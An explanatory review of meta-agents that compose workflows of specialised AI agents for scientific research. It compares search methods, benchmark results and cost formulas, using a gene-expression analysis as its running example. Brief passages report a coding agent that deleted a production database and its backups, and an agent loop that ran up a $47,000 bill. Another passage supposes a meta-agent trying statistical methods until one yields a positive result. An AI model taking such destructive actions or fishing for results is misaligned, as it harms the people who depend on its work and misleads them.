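# Meta-agents that compose workflows of specialised AI agents, and how far their designs can be trusted

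## What a meta-agent does and what it works with

A meta-agent is an AI system that designs a workflow for other AI systems to carry out, and sometimes redesigns it during the work. It reads a task, picks specialised agents and software tools from an available set, and decides the order they run in and what passes between them. In scientific research, it makes decisions that a researcher normally makes: which program cleans the data, which test to run and what checks the result.

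*Position* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Intelligent Science Laboratories" with three layers, and puts a meta-agent near the centre of the design. Large general-purpose AI models supply scientific knowledge and hypotheses, a middle layer of agents turns a hypothesis into a sequence of jobs, and robots do the physical experiments. The meta-agent is in the middle layer. It observes the type of problem, the available data and the constraints of the field, composes a chain of specialised agents from a library, and reconfigures the chain when an experiment gives an unexpected result. Zhang and colleagues propose a meta-agent because most multi-agent systems for science follow predefined workflows, which transfer badly between fields that divide up their work differently.

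This position paper describes the meta-agent in little more than a paragraph and reports no experiment on it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that agents communicate inefficiently and lose track of the knowledge they are supposed to share, and that many scientific tools are graphical programs or physical instruments that no simple software call can operate.

The proposal grades laboratories by autonomy. At Level 0, machines run fixed scripts and people make every decision. At Level 1, the system plans locally and adapts a little, but needs human help with anything new. A Level 2 laboratory runs whole experiments in a closed loop, adjusts its plans as data arrive and matches a trained researcher in familiar fields. A Level 3 laboratory also improves itself continually and, in some fields, gets better results than human experts. The meta-agent as described needs at least Level 2. The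 proposal gives no test for deciding which level a real laboratory has reached.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes a similar layer called SCION. By its account, scientists do this job themselves today. They translate their intentions into tool calls, carry data between incompatible programs, watch for failures, and decide when to retry, branch off or give up. SCION would take over this operational work, and people would still choose the scientific question.

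### Agents, tools and the library

Suppose a biologist has muscle samples from 40 people, 20 with a disease and 20 without, and a file recording how active each of 20,000 genes is in each sample. The biologist asks a meta-agent to load the data, find the genes whose activity differs between the two groups, and interpret them.

Real analyses of this kind are harder than they sound. *GenoMAS* (2025), which presents a multi-agent system built for them, also tested six existing agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Manus. It reports that all six fell short because they offered too little control over the exact procedure. Those agents date from mid-2025 and current ones are far stronger, so the trial is better evidence of the task's pitfalls than of what AI can do now.

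A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. On its own it can suggest how to analyse the biologist's file but cannot open it. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and some means of acting, and lets it work in several steps, reading the result of each before taking the next. A tool is a single action that an agent can call, such as a database query or a statistical routine. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) also requires an agent to have a private memory that lasts from one turn to the next. By that definition, a critic is an agent only if it keeps notes throughout a run; otherwise it is a module. Papers differ in what they count as an agent. Here, a specialised agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools for one kind of subtask.

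Different people write these tools, and connecting each one by hand is slow. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that gives AI applications one common way to reach outside data and software. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has belonged to a foundation under the Linux Foundation since December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents from different makers find one another and delegate work (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Research Agents*). Zhang and colleagues want an interface like MCP for specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Each model would appear to the meta-agent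 as a function with declared inputs, outputs and side effects. A meta-agent cannot use any of these standards to judge whether a particular statistical test suits 40 muscle samples.

The component library is the set of agents, tools and written procedures that the meta-agent can choose from. For the biologist's request, it might hold a data-loading agent, several statistical agents, a database of gene functions, a literature search and a model judge, which is a language model that scores the output of other models. The judge could grade the final write-up on whether each claim follows from the list of genes.

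### The workflow as a graph

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines a workflow as a directed graph G = (N, E), where N is the set of agents and E is the set of edges connecting them. Each agent nᵢ is a triple (bᵢ, pᵢ, τᵢ) of a base model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that give the agent its role) and a set of tools. An edge carries a message from one agent to another, and may also carry a condition, such as "go this way only if the list is empty", or code that reshapes the message. *FlowScout* (2026) also allows nodes that contain no language model, only a tool and the arguments for calling it. Such a node could load a file in a standard format.

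For the biologist, the meta-agent reads the request, the file's layout, the group labels and any constraints, such as a spending limit or a rule that patient data must stay on the hospital's own computers. It then picks three agents and connects them in sequence.

| Step | Tools | What the agent hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Code interpreter | A table of 20,000 genes by 40 samples, with a group label for every sample |
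| Compare | Statistics package | The genes that differ, with the size of each difference and a p-value corrected for 20,000 tests |
| Interpret | Gene-function database, literature search | A short account of what those genes do, with references |

The designer is the model that writes this plan, and the executors are the models that carry out its steps. They need not be the same model. In the experiments of *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Claude Sonnet 4 designed workflows for the smaller GPT-4o-mini to execute. The designer could also have given each step a different base model, but choosing models as well as prompts, tools and connections multiplies the number of possible designs, so many automatic design systems use one base model for every step.

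Much of the design is in the edges, the handoffs between agents. If the loading agent passes on the table but drops the group labels, the comparison agent has to stop or guess, however capable it is. Some systems therefore give every handoff a declared type that a program can check.

### When no gene differs

If the comparison agent returns an empty list, the interpretation agent has nothing to interpret, but it may still produce a write-up if its instructions require one.

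The cause may be a mistake, such as group labels that the loading step scrambled. Fixing and rerunning that step alone is local repair. Re-planning changes the rest of the workflow in light of the result. One legitimate change would be to replace the gene-by-gene comparison with gene set enrichment analysis. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) introduced this method, which tests groups of related genes because they can shift together by amounts too small for any single gene to stand out. The meta-agent can also stop and report that the data show no difference, which may be true.

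Human analysts re-plan in this way too. *Pathway level analysis of gene expression using singular value decomposition* used muscle data from 17 people with type 2 diabetes, 17 with normal glucose tolerance and 9 in between. No pathway (a group of genes that work together) differed significantly between the groups, and the lowest p-value was 0.4. The analysts then looked for correlations with continuous measurements instead, and found that the activity of the oxidative phosphorylation pathway fell as blood glucose rose. This was sensible because a continuous measurement holds more information than a diagnosis.

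The same diabetes data also show the danger of choosing a method by its result. *Microarray-based gene set analysis* ran six methods on them, and only one found a significant change in oxidative phosphorylation after correction for multiple testing. The probable reason is that this method computes its p-values by shuffling genes instead of patients, and so tests a different hypothesis from the one a reader would assume. A meta-agent that had all six methods in its library and was told to find something could try them until it got the one positive result. Even if every test is sound, ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one. The biologist could not tell such a false alarm from a solid finding unless the workflow also reported the nine tests that found nothing.

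### Three moments of design

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 papers and other resources, sorts systems by when they fix the workflow's structure.

Some meta-agents design a workflow once per type of task. The designer would try many workflows on old gene-expression datasets with known answers, keep the best one, and send every later dataset through it. AFlow, which searches over possible workflow graphs, works this way. Others design once per task, just before the work starts. Such a designer might notice that two laboratories processed the biologist's samples and add a correction that the next dataset would not need. *FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a query-level meta-agent, because it builds one system per request, and contrasts it with the task-level kind, which builds one system for, say, all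 code generation. A third kind designs repeatedly during a task, as DyFlow does by alternating between a designer and an executor. Only this kind can respond to the empty gene list by adding a step that nobody had planned.

Yue and colleagues count a workflow as static even if it contains a branch such as "if no gene passes, run the gene-set test", because someone wrote the branch in advance. They also separate three things that descriptions of these systems often blur: the reusable template, the realised graph (the structure a particular run actually used) and the trace, which records every action, result and cost. For the biologist, the template might include the gene-set branch, the realised graph shows whether the run took it, and the trace shows what each test returned.

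Fixing the structure early lets people inspect a finished workflow, test it and estimate its cost before anyone relies on it. But tools and data change, and assumptions that held during the search may stop holding. Redesigning the workflow during a task copes better with surprises, but it is harder to validate, and costs can keep growing unless something stops the process. Yue and colleagues suggest asking how little flexibility a task needs, which seems the right question.

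### Managers and designers

The name "meta-agent" is a poor guide to what a system does. In *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for research in applied mathematics, a "MetaAgent" discusses the topic with the user, writes a research plan and then calls six agents in sequence, from literature survey to final writing. The plan's content varies, but the six agents stay the same. The "Meta Agent" of *PeroMAS* (2026), which looks for new perovskite materials, directs a fixed set of four agents. It has a little more freedom, because it can skip a subtask when valid data already exist, but it has no evident way of adding one.

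Akhbari distinguishes routing, which decides who acts next within a given structure, from meta-control, which changes the structure itself, for instance by adding or retiring an agent, splitting the work into branches, or granting and withdrawing tools. A fixed pipeline has routing but no meta-control. In MetaGPT, for example, language models play a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, who hand documents down a line in the same order every time. Of the ten systems Akhbari classifies, five deliberately include meta-control in their design, and none of the ten changes an agent's access to tools during a run.

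The orchestrator in *Mimosa Framework* (2026) chooses the workflow's structure. It takes the best workflow so far and the feedback on it, makes one change, runs the new version and repeats. For the biologist's request, a manager like the one in *ReasFlow* would always call Load, Compare and Interpret, while Mimosa's orchestrator could add a quality check between Load and Compare and keep it if the result improved.

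A system can also have no workflow. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a main agent that coordinates others only by writing them messages as it runs. Such an agent may loop, skip a required step or act before checking that it should. Developers fix the workflow graph in advance largely to prevent this, so a meta-agent that changes the graph during a run loses some of that predictability.

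### Three senses of trust

For the biologist, trusting the workflow may mean trusting that its output is correct, so that the listed genes really differ and the interpretation is sound. It may also mean trusting that the system's own score is informative, or that the system stays within safe limits. A workflow can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it could name the right genes but send patient data to an outside server in the process.

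A meta-agent uses the score to choose between workflows. Yue and colleagues express the aim of workflow design as maximising the expected value of R − λC, where R is the quality of a run, C its cost, and λ the weight given to cost. There is no answer key for the biologist's data, so R has to come from a stand-in such as a model judge. Akhbari calls the difference between the stand-in's score and the true quality the proxy-quality gap, and points out that selection can widen it. The more runs a system ranks, the more likely it is that the winner's score is too high. If the judge overrates confident prose about disease mechanisms, using its scores to pick the best of fifty workflows will favour confident prose.

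Safe limits cover what the system spends, exposes and deletes while it works. Chen and colleagues describe a loop between agents that ran up a bill of $47,000 on a job that should have cost less than $50. In their reconstruction, each step is sound on its own, but the checking step always returns the work to the analysis step, and the workflow has no way out of the loop. In another incident, which also involved no attacker, a coding agent trying to fix a configuration error wiped a company's production database and its backups, because it had excessive access rights and no human had to confirm the deletion.

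Chen and colleagues then collected 861 problem reports from 13 software frameworks for building workflows, and traced 783 of them to the workflow's own logic. Only about a quarter of these faults are visible in the graph's structure. The rest depend on how the steps behave, for example when two agents write to the same slot at once and one result overwrites the other. In the biologist's workflow, a fault like that could lose half the gene list without raising an error.

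## The case for finding workflows by scored search

Scored search means trying many candidate workflows on questions with known answers and keeping the best scorer. One argument for it comes from the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers once specified by hand the features a program should look for in an image, until neural networks that learned their own features did better. Automated searches later found better layouts for those networks than people had. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, expect that as computing power and data grow, automated search will also outdo people at designing agents. They also argue that researchers have probably found only some of the useful building blocks, and that even with all of them, people would need a very long time to work out how to combine them for each application.

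A scored search needs a space of possible designs, a method for moving through it and a way to score the designs it finds. Hu and colleagues chose ordinary program code as the space. Python can express any computation, so a search over Python programs can in principle reach any agent, whereas a search that only rewords prompts cannot add a step or a loop. Language models also write code well, and people can read the result.

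The analogy with computer vision is weaker for scoring. Image researchers had huge collections of labelled pictures, but the biologist with 40 muscle samples would need old gene-expression studies with known correct answers, which are much scarcer.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search to test the idea, with GPT-4 as the designer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the executor. The designer has to write a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies the basics, such as a command for calling a model.

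1. The designer reads the archive, which holds every agent so far with its score. At the start it contains familiar hand-made designs, such as having one model reason step by step or having several debate.
2. The designer describes a new agent in words and then writes it as code.
3. It reviews its own design twice, to make sure that the design is new.
4. The system runs the agent on a validation set, a group of questions reserved for choosing between candidates. If the code fails, the designer repairs it, up to five times.
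5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

The search ran for 25 or 30 rounds, depending on the benchmark. The designer's instructions are to produce agents that are interesting as well as accurate, because a design that scores poorly may contain a part that a later design can use. Later designs did reuse earlier parts on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids. In round 3 the designer produced an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later agents often reused that pattern. The best agent also merged three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, which had not scored well at first.

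On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, the best agent found by the search scored 79.4, against 65.8 for the best hand-made design. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, the best agent found scored 53.4%, against 39.0%. The agents also did well on questions the search had never used. One from the MGSM search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, against 43.6% for the best hand-made design.

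The improvement was smallest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the best agent scored 34.6% against 31.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gain may be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did not know enough science, and rearranging calls to a model cannot supply knowledge it lacks.

The designs also reflected the weaknesses of the model that ran them. The best ARC agent for GPT-3.5 relied on an elaborate feedback mechanism, but an agent with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement did better on stronger models. The ARC scores are also somewhat inflated by luck, because Hu and colleagues picked their top three agents by test score. The best of the three reached 13.7% with GPT-3.5, against 8.0% for the best hand-made design.

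### AFlow and tree search

In Meta Agent Search, the designer reads one long list of everything it has tried. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFlow* that such a list becomes less useful to the designer as it grows. AFlow instead keeps its records in a tree, where each point is a complete workflow and each branch from it is one edit to that workflow. It searches the tree with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which explores high-scoring branches more often but still occasionally tries the others.

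AFlow first sets aside a fifth of the dataset for validation. It runs a blank workflow five times on those questions and keeps the ones whose scores varied most, presumably because a question that always gives the same result does little to distinguish similar designs. Then it repeats four steps.

**Select.** AFlow picks a workflow to edit from among the top scorers and the original blank one. If there are n of them and workflow i has score sᵢ, its chance of selection is

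P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. The first term gives every workflow an equal small chance, and the second favours high scores. If scores are in percentage points and three workflows stand at 90, 88 and 80, their chances are about 61%, 31% and 8%.

In the expansion step, a designer model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments) makes one change to the chosen workflow. It may reword a prompt, change a connection or add an operator, which is a ready-made block such as "review and revise" or "ask several times and combine the answers". The designer's input includes a record of which edits to this workflow have already helped or hurt, and logs of the workflow's wrong answers beside the right ones.

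**Evaluate.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and takes the average.

The search stores the edit and whether it helped with the parent workflow, so the next visit to that branch starts from this record.

The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the top scores stop rising. On GSM8K, the successful path added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and changed prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5, the designer tried a reviewer that altered finished answers without doing any reasoning, and accuracy fell. In round 14, it tried rephrasing each problem, but the rephrasing focused too much on discounts, and accuracy fell again. A human engineer might have made either mistake. The search differs mainly in that it tests every edit and records the results.

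AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks of question answering, coding and maths, with GPT-4o-mini as the executor. A single plain call to the same model averaged 72.8, and the best hand-made method, which asks five times and takes the most common answer, averaged 76.0. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, worse than the plain call, so search does not always find a good workflow.

AFlow's workflow raised GPT-4o-mini's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 87.0% to 94.7%, which put the small model ahead of a plain call to the larger GPT-4o. The same workflow raised GPT-4o's score by 2.3 points. Workflows also worked better with the models used to find them. The best workflow for a DeepSeek model scored 90.8% when GPT-4o-mini ran it, almost 4 points below the workflow found for GPT-4o-mini. A laboratory that changes its model may therefore need to search for a new workflow.

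### A different workflow for each question

Both searches produce one workflow for a whole class of questions. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, object that this wastes money, since simple arithmetic needs one call to a model and abstract algebra may need many. Their system, MaAS, learns a probability distribution over workflows and samples a new one from it for each question.

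A MaAS workflow has up to four layers, each with one or more operators, such as step-by-step reasoning, a debate, or a loop that alternates between thinking and using tools. A small neural network called the controller scores each available operator based on the question and the operators chosen so far. MaAS adds operators to the layer, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores total more than 0.3. It therefore picks only one operator if the top score is high enough, and several if the scores are evenly spread. One of the operators ends the workflow. On two easy example questions, the controller gave this operator probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer.

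MaAS trains on questions with known answers. For each question, it draws four workflows and runs them. It then makes workflows with a high R − λC more likely to be drawn, where R measures correctness, C is cost and λ sets how much cost counts. A language model also reads the results and proposes changes to the operators' prompts and structure.

MaAS averaged 83.59% on five maths and coding benchmarks, slightly above AFlow's 82.25%, but the larger difference was in cost. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training MaAS cost $3.38, while AFlow's search cost $22.50. Running the test set cost $0.42 with MaAS and $1.66 with AFlow. Removing the operator that lets MaAS stop early barely changed accuracy on MATH but raised the cost per question by about a fifth.

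The accuracy gap was much wider on GAIA, which mixes web searches, file reading and other jobs that need different tools. MaAS scored 20.69%, AFlow 8.00% and a plain call 4.65%. Real research also mixes different kinds of work, which is a reason to choose the workflow separately for each question.

### BayesFlow

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, treat design as sampling from a probability distribution instead of hunting for one optimum. Their target is

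q(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(R(s)),

where s is a workflow, p(s) is the probability that the designer model would write it without any feedback, and R(s) is its accuracy on the validation set, from 0 to 1. Good workflows then turn up more often than the designer's habits alone would produce them.

BayesFlow writes its workflows one step at a time. It keeps a pool of partial workflows, adds a step to each, and has the designer finish each one in several ways. It runs the finished versions and uses their scores to judge how promising each partial workflow is. It then copies the promising ones, drops the poor ones and moves on to the next step. This procedure cannot repair a bad early step, so a second component, modelled on AFlow's search, edits complete workflows and adds them to the pool.

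Yuan and colleagues prove that, without the second component, the samples converge on the target distribution as their number grows. This guarantee is limited because R is at most 1, so the factor exp(R) gives a perfect workflow only about 2.7 times the weight of a useless one. The theorem also does not cover BayesFlow's final choice, which is the workflow with the highest validation score found during the search.

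With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the executor, BayesFlow averaged 80.8 across six benchmarks, compared with 76.2 for AFlow. Half of that gap comes from HotpotQA, where AFlow sometimes failed to produce an effective workflow. With a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, BayesFlow averaged 63.4 and AFlow 59.9. Yuan and colleagues also report a gain of up to 65 points over plain prompting. That gain is on GSM8K, where the small model scored 24.7% when given only the question and 90.6% with BayesFlow's workflow. A one-line instruction to reason step by step also raised the model's score to 90.6%, so the search gave no additional accuracy on that benchmark.

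BayesFlow's design phase was usually cheaper than AFlow's, partly because it ran each candidate through the validation questions once instead of five times. On DROP, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the designer, BayesFlow used 14.5 million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), compared with AFlow's 79.2 million. One exception was MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, where BayesFlow produced more than four times as much output as AFlow with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the designer.

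A sampler also produces a collection of workflows, which may be more useful than the best one alone. On 100 MATH problems, BayesFlow's top workflow scored 74%. A majority vote among its top eight scored 78%, and at least one of the eight was right on 86%. Perfect selection among the eight would therefore have gained 12 points over the top workflow, while voting gained 4. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (2026) builds this into the search. Its method keeps a set of workflows and values each one by what it adds to the set, accounting for errors in the final choice between them and the cost of each run.

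### HierFlow

HierFlow (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a new search for each question while answering it, with no search in advance.

In HierFlow, the designer proposes three ways of breaking the question into subtasks. HierFlow picks one using a score that combines a model judge's ratings with a measure of how evenly the subtasks depend on one another. It then makes a quick first attempt at each subtask, and a gate determines whether to search for a better one. The gate multiplies how much of the subtask's search space is still unexplored by how uncertain the judge's written assessment is, as estimated from the probabilities of its words. If the product is above a threshold, HierFlow runs a small tree search over code for that subtask. If at least half of the candidates crash, or their scores differ widely, it revises the breakdown and resumes from the earliest subtask affected.

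With GPT-4o-mini, HierFlow averaged 78.74 on five benchmarks, ahead of MaAS at 77.42 and AFlow at 76.96. Its parts depend on one another. When Li and colleagues froze the initial breakdown, accuracy on MATH fell from 53.70% to 50.62%. When they instead removed the gate, so that every subtask got a search, accuracy rose to 55.14% and the cost per question rose from 2.0 to 2.7 cents. An average MATH question took about four minutes.

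HierFlow uses a model judge to score workflows during the search, so it needs no answer key, and the biologist could run it directly on the muscle data. However, its choices are only as good as the judge's scores.

Li and colleagues also tested the older systems on new kinds of question, and their results were much less encouraging than those of Hu and colleagues. A workflow that AFlow had found on coding problems scored 66.63 on HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that draw on several documents, while a plain call scored 67.25. MaAS and Meta Agent Search also scored below the plain call in the same test. It seems unwise to rely on a searched workflow for a new type of work without testing it there first.

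### What the designer learns from its earlier designs

Meta Agent Search assumes that a designer improves by reading its own past work. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this assumption in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They ran three versions of the search for 30 rounds each, with GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 as the executor. All three began with the same seven hand-made agents and differed only in the information given to the designer before each new design.

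In the first version, El and colleagues showed the meta-agent every earlier design, as in the original method. In the second, they showed it only the seven starting agents and their scores, so each round was a fresh attempt. In the third, they showed it the seven highest-scoring agents so far, as parents for the next design. They chose the best agent from each run on one set of questions and tested it on another.

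| Test set | Best starting agent | All earlier designs shown | None of its own designs shown | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (maths) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Every version beat the starting agents on average, so the search did find improvements. But showing the designer its whole history gave results 3.7 points worse than hiding it. This fits the complaint about long lists that led to AFlow's tree.

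Most of the difference comes from MGSM, where it was more than 10 points. On the other three benchmarks it averaged 1.3 points, and each figure is the mean of only three runs, whose results on a single benchmark could differ by several points. El and colleagues conclude that choosing good parents improves the search further. It did so by 0.3 points on the questions used for choosing agents, but the version without memory was 0.7 points ahead on the test questions, and three runs are too few to tell whether a gap of that size is real. The science results are again the weakest, with two of the three versions scoring below the best starting agent.

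The winning agents also scored lower on new questions than on the ones used to choose them. In the version without memory, their average fell from 60.0 to 55.9, as one would expect when agents are chosen for having the highest of many noisy scores.

El and colleagues then asked whether the designs complemented one another. If different agents solved different questions, a system could keep several and send each question to the right one. They compared which questions each agent got right and found that the agents tended to succeed on the same ones, especially when the designer worked from the best parents. Their similarity measure makes strong agents look more alike than weak ones, but a second measure gave the same pattern. In the version without memory, at least one of the 90 agents designed over three runs answered correctly on 95.9% of questions. This is weaker evidence of variety on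 multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, where 90 partly random guessers would also cover most of the questions between them.

The study used two models that are now old and covered only methods that draft an agent, score it and repeat. It did not test AFlow's tree or MaAS's trained controller. All three versions it tested improved on the hand-made agents, so the basic case for search still holds. But thirty independent attempts did about as well as thirty that built on one another, which undermines the belief that these searches accumulate knowledge as they go.

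### When a search pays for itself

Searching for a workflow costs money before the workflow answers any real questions. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that an AFlow search on the recommended settings costs about $44. El and colleagues calculated how many questions a designed agent must answer before its cost per correct answer drops below that of the best starting agent.

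Suppose the old agent costs c_h per question and gets a fraction a_h of them right. It then spends c_h/a_h for each correct answer. The new agent costs C₀ to design and c per question to run, and it gets a fraction a right. After n questions it has cost C₀ + nc and given na correct answers. The two agents are level when

(C₀ + nc) / (na) = c_h / a_h.

Multiplying both sides by na and solving for n gives

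n = C₀ / (a·c_h/a_h − c).

The term a·c_h/a_h is the old agent's cost of getting as many correct answers as the new agent averages per question. The bracket is therefore the saving per question, and n is the number of questions needed to repay the design cost.

In an invented example, the search costs $300. The new agent costs 1.1 cents per question and is right 72% of the time, and the old one costs 1 cent and is right 60% of the time. The new agent averages 0.72 correct answers per question, which would cost 0.72 × 1/0.60 = 1.2 cents with the old one. The new agent therefore saves 0.1 cents per question, so the search pays for itself after 300,000 questions.

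If the new agent is right only 66% of the time, getting as many correct answers from the old agent costs 0.66 × 1/0.60 = 1.1 cents, the same as running the new agent. Accuracy and running cost have both risen by 10%, so no number of questions will repay the $300. On this measure, a search can pay for itself only if it raises accuracy by a larger proportion than it raises the running cost.

El and colleagues found that the search recovered its cost on two of their four benchmarks, DROP and MMLU, and only in the version without memory. Both took about 15,000 questions to break even. On MGSM, the same version raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, the largest gain, but never broke even. By the formula, the new agents must have cost at least a third more to run than the old one.

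Other results look different through the same formula. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) compared 28,568 workflows on logic puzzles. Those whose agents shared a memory scored 0.23 on average, against 0.15 for the rest, the biggest advantage of any pattern in the study. They also cost just over twice as much, so each unit of score was dearer. (The two groups may differ in other ways too, so the memory need not be the cause.)

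AFlow raised accuracy on MATH from 46.29% for a plain call to 51.28%, a relative gain of about 11%. Its cost per correct answer could therefore be lower than the plain call's only if its workflow cost less than 11% more to run, which is hardly possible for a workflow that calls the same model several times.

The system used for comparison matters just as much. In experiments by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, a multi-agent debate cost $6.76 to run on the MATH test set and scored 48.54%. MaAS scored 51.82% and cost $3.80 for training and testing combined. Fixing a workflow in advance can also save money compared with letting an agent decide what to do at every step. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), fixed workflows cost less than half as much on average as agents given the same tools.

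A similar calculation applies to whether to pay for the search in advance or per question. HierFlow costs 2 cents a question on MATH and avoids the $22.50 that AFlow spends on designing a workflow. AFlow's finished workflow then costs about a third of a cent per question, so AFlow becomes cheaper overall after roughly 1,400 questions. HierFlow's arrangement would be better for a laboratory that runs a few dozen unusual analyses a year, while AFlow's would be better for a company that handles thousands of similar requests a day.

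Cost per correct answer suits tasks in which a checker can recognise a right answer and a wrong one costs only another attempt. El and colleagues say as much about their own analysis. In research, a wrong answer can send a group after the wrong gene for months. If each correct answer is worth v, the search pays once the extra correct answers are worth more than the extra costs:

n = C₀ / ((a − a_h)·v − (c − c_h)).

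At the same invented prices, the 66% agent that never paid for itself would do so if a correct analysis were worth $100. It gives six more correct analyses in every hundred, which adds an average of $6 per analysis and recovers the $300 search cost after 50 analyses. The price of the search is therefore a minor concern for the biologist, and it is harder to get enough solved cases to show that the six-point gain is real.

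### Reusing earlier searches

Designing workflows also takes less computation per task if one search can serve many tasks. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, noticed that separate searches for the same kind of problem produce similar workflows. For maths problems, the workflows tend to solve the problem in several ways and then verify the answer. For coding problems, they tend to run the code, read the errors and try again in a loop. If the results are this predictable, running a new search for every task is wasteful.

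The SWIFT system compares high-scoring and low-scoring workflows from past searches once and draws general rules from them. For a new task, the designer gets a short description, the rules and some successful workflows from other tasks. It then writes a complete workflow in one go, for less than a cent. In the invented example of the 72% agent, a design costing one cent would pay for itself after ten questions instead of 300,000.

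SWIFT averaged 85.34% on five benchmarks, compared with 83.59% for MaAS and 82.25% for AFlow. Du and colleagues took the older systems' figures from the MaAS paper instead of rerunning them, so different set-ups may explain part of the gap. They think some of SWIFT's advantage comes from avoiding the validation set, since a search can fit its workflow to the quirks of a few questions. When they replaced every operator name in the example workflows with a random string, SWIFT kept over 93% of its performance, which suggests that the designer learns mainly from the examples' structure and not from labels such as "review".

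This weakens the case for running a search on every new task, but SWIFT still depends on searches that others have already run. Those searches covered four maths and coding benchmarks, and Du and colleagues tested the system on five more, also in maths and coding. The gains were largest on maths problems similar to the examples. They were smallest on BigCodeBench, a harder coding test, where most failures came from missing software packages, which changing a workflow's structure would not fix. An analysis of muscle samples is even less like SWIFT's examples.

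## The case for training the designer and letting it redesign mid-task

Most scored searches settle on a workflow before the real task begins. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAS²*, call this "generate-once-and-deploy" and argue that it copes badly when networks fail, tools crash or files go missing while a workflow runs. A surprising result causes a less obvious problem, because a fixed workflow would still send the biologist's empty gene list on for interpretation.

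The designer in AFlow and Meta Agent Search is an off-the-shelf language model, and it also stays the same after writing hundreds of workflows. It can learn only from the record of earlier designs in its prompt, and El and colleagues found that showing a designer its whole record gave worse results than hiding it. The alternative is to train the designer, updating the model according to whether its workflows succeed or fail.

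A system can adopt either idea without the other. EvoMAS combines them and gives the clearest formal account of redesigning during a task.

### Redesign as a series of decisions

*EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. The model has a state, an action and a reward.

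The state sₜ is a written summary of the task at stage t. It holds the overall goal, the current subtask, the results of finished subtasks and feedback on the last attempt.

The action is a whole workflow, Gₜ = (Vₜ, Eₜ). The agents Vₜ come from a fixed pool and sit in up to three layers. The edges Eₜ connect every agent in one layer to every agent in the next. Running the workflow produces a record ξₜ of messages, tool results and an evaluator's verdict, and the system uses it to write the next state:

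sₜ₊₁ = μ(τ, sₜ, Gₜ, ξₜ),

where τ is the task and μ is the updating procedure. The reward U(τ) comes only at the end, when the benchmark marks the final answer right or wrong. The aim is to find a rule for choosing Gₜ from sₜ that makes the expected reward as high as possible.

A small neural network, the workflow adapter, makes the choice. It compares the state with a description of each agent and gives agent i a similarity score αᵢ, which it converts into a probability:

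pᵢ = exp(αᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ/λ).

A lower λ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring agents. The adapter then fills each layer up to a set threshold, much as MaAS does, but draws agents at random according to these probabilities instead of starting with the highest-scoring. Training changes only this adapter, not the language models that plan, evaluate and do the work.

One GAIA task is to calculate how long Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace. EvoMAS breaks it into finding the pace, finding the distance and calculating the time.

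In the first round, the state contains the question and the plan but no results yet, and the current subtask is to find the pace. The adapter reads this and draws a workflow. It tends to favour agents that gather information early in a task. The agents run, and the evaluator, which can do its own web searches, checks their answer. If the evaluator accepts the answer, ordinary code writes the pace, about 21 kilometres per hour, into the state.

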